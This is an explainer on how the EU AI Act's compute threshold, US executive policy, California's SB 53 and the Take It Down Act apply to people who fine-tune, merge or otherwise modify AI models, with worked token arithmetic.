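The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a modifier also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is powerful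 enough to count as a systemic risk.

Very few hobbyists will come close to the threshold of one-third of the original training compute. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes. If the developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 15,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 7.5 million tokens, and the threshold is more than 600,000 times that.

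The compute test spares a clinic that fine-tunes a model with an adapter a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Merging and quantization involve no training, and removing refusals takes very little training, so the test won't make people who do these things providers. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, however, someone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on a provider's duties, however little compute the change takes. Adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants is one example.

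The United States has no equivalent federal rule for people who modify models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lambert and Xu (2026) worried in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that later measures might restrict or ban open models, deliberately or by accident. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes a developer's later fine-tuning, but someone who adapts a small model at home falls far below the threshold.

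Other American laws apply to what people do with a modified model. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the intruder uses. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover the models that people use to make such images.
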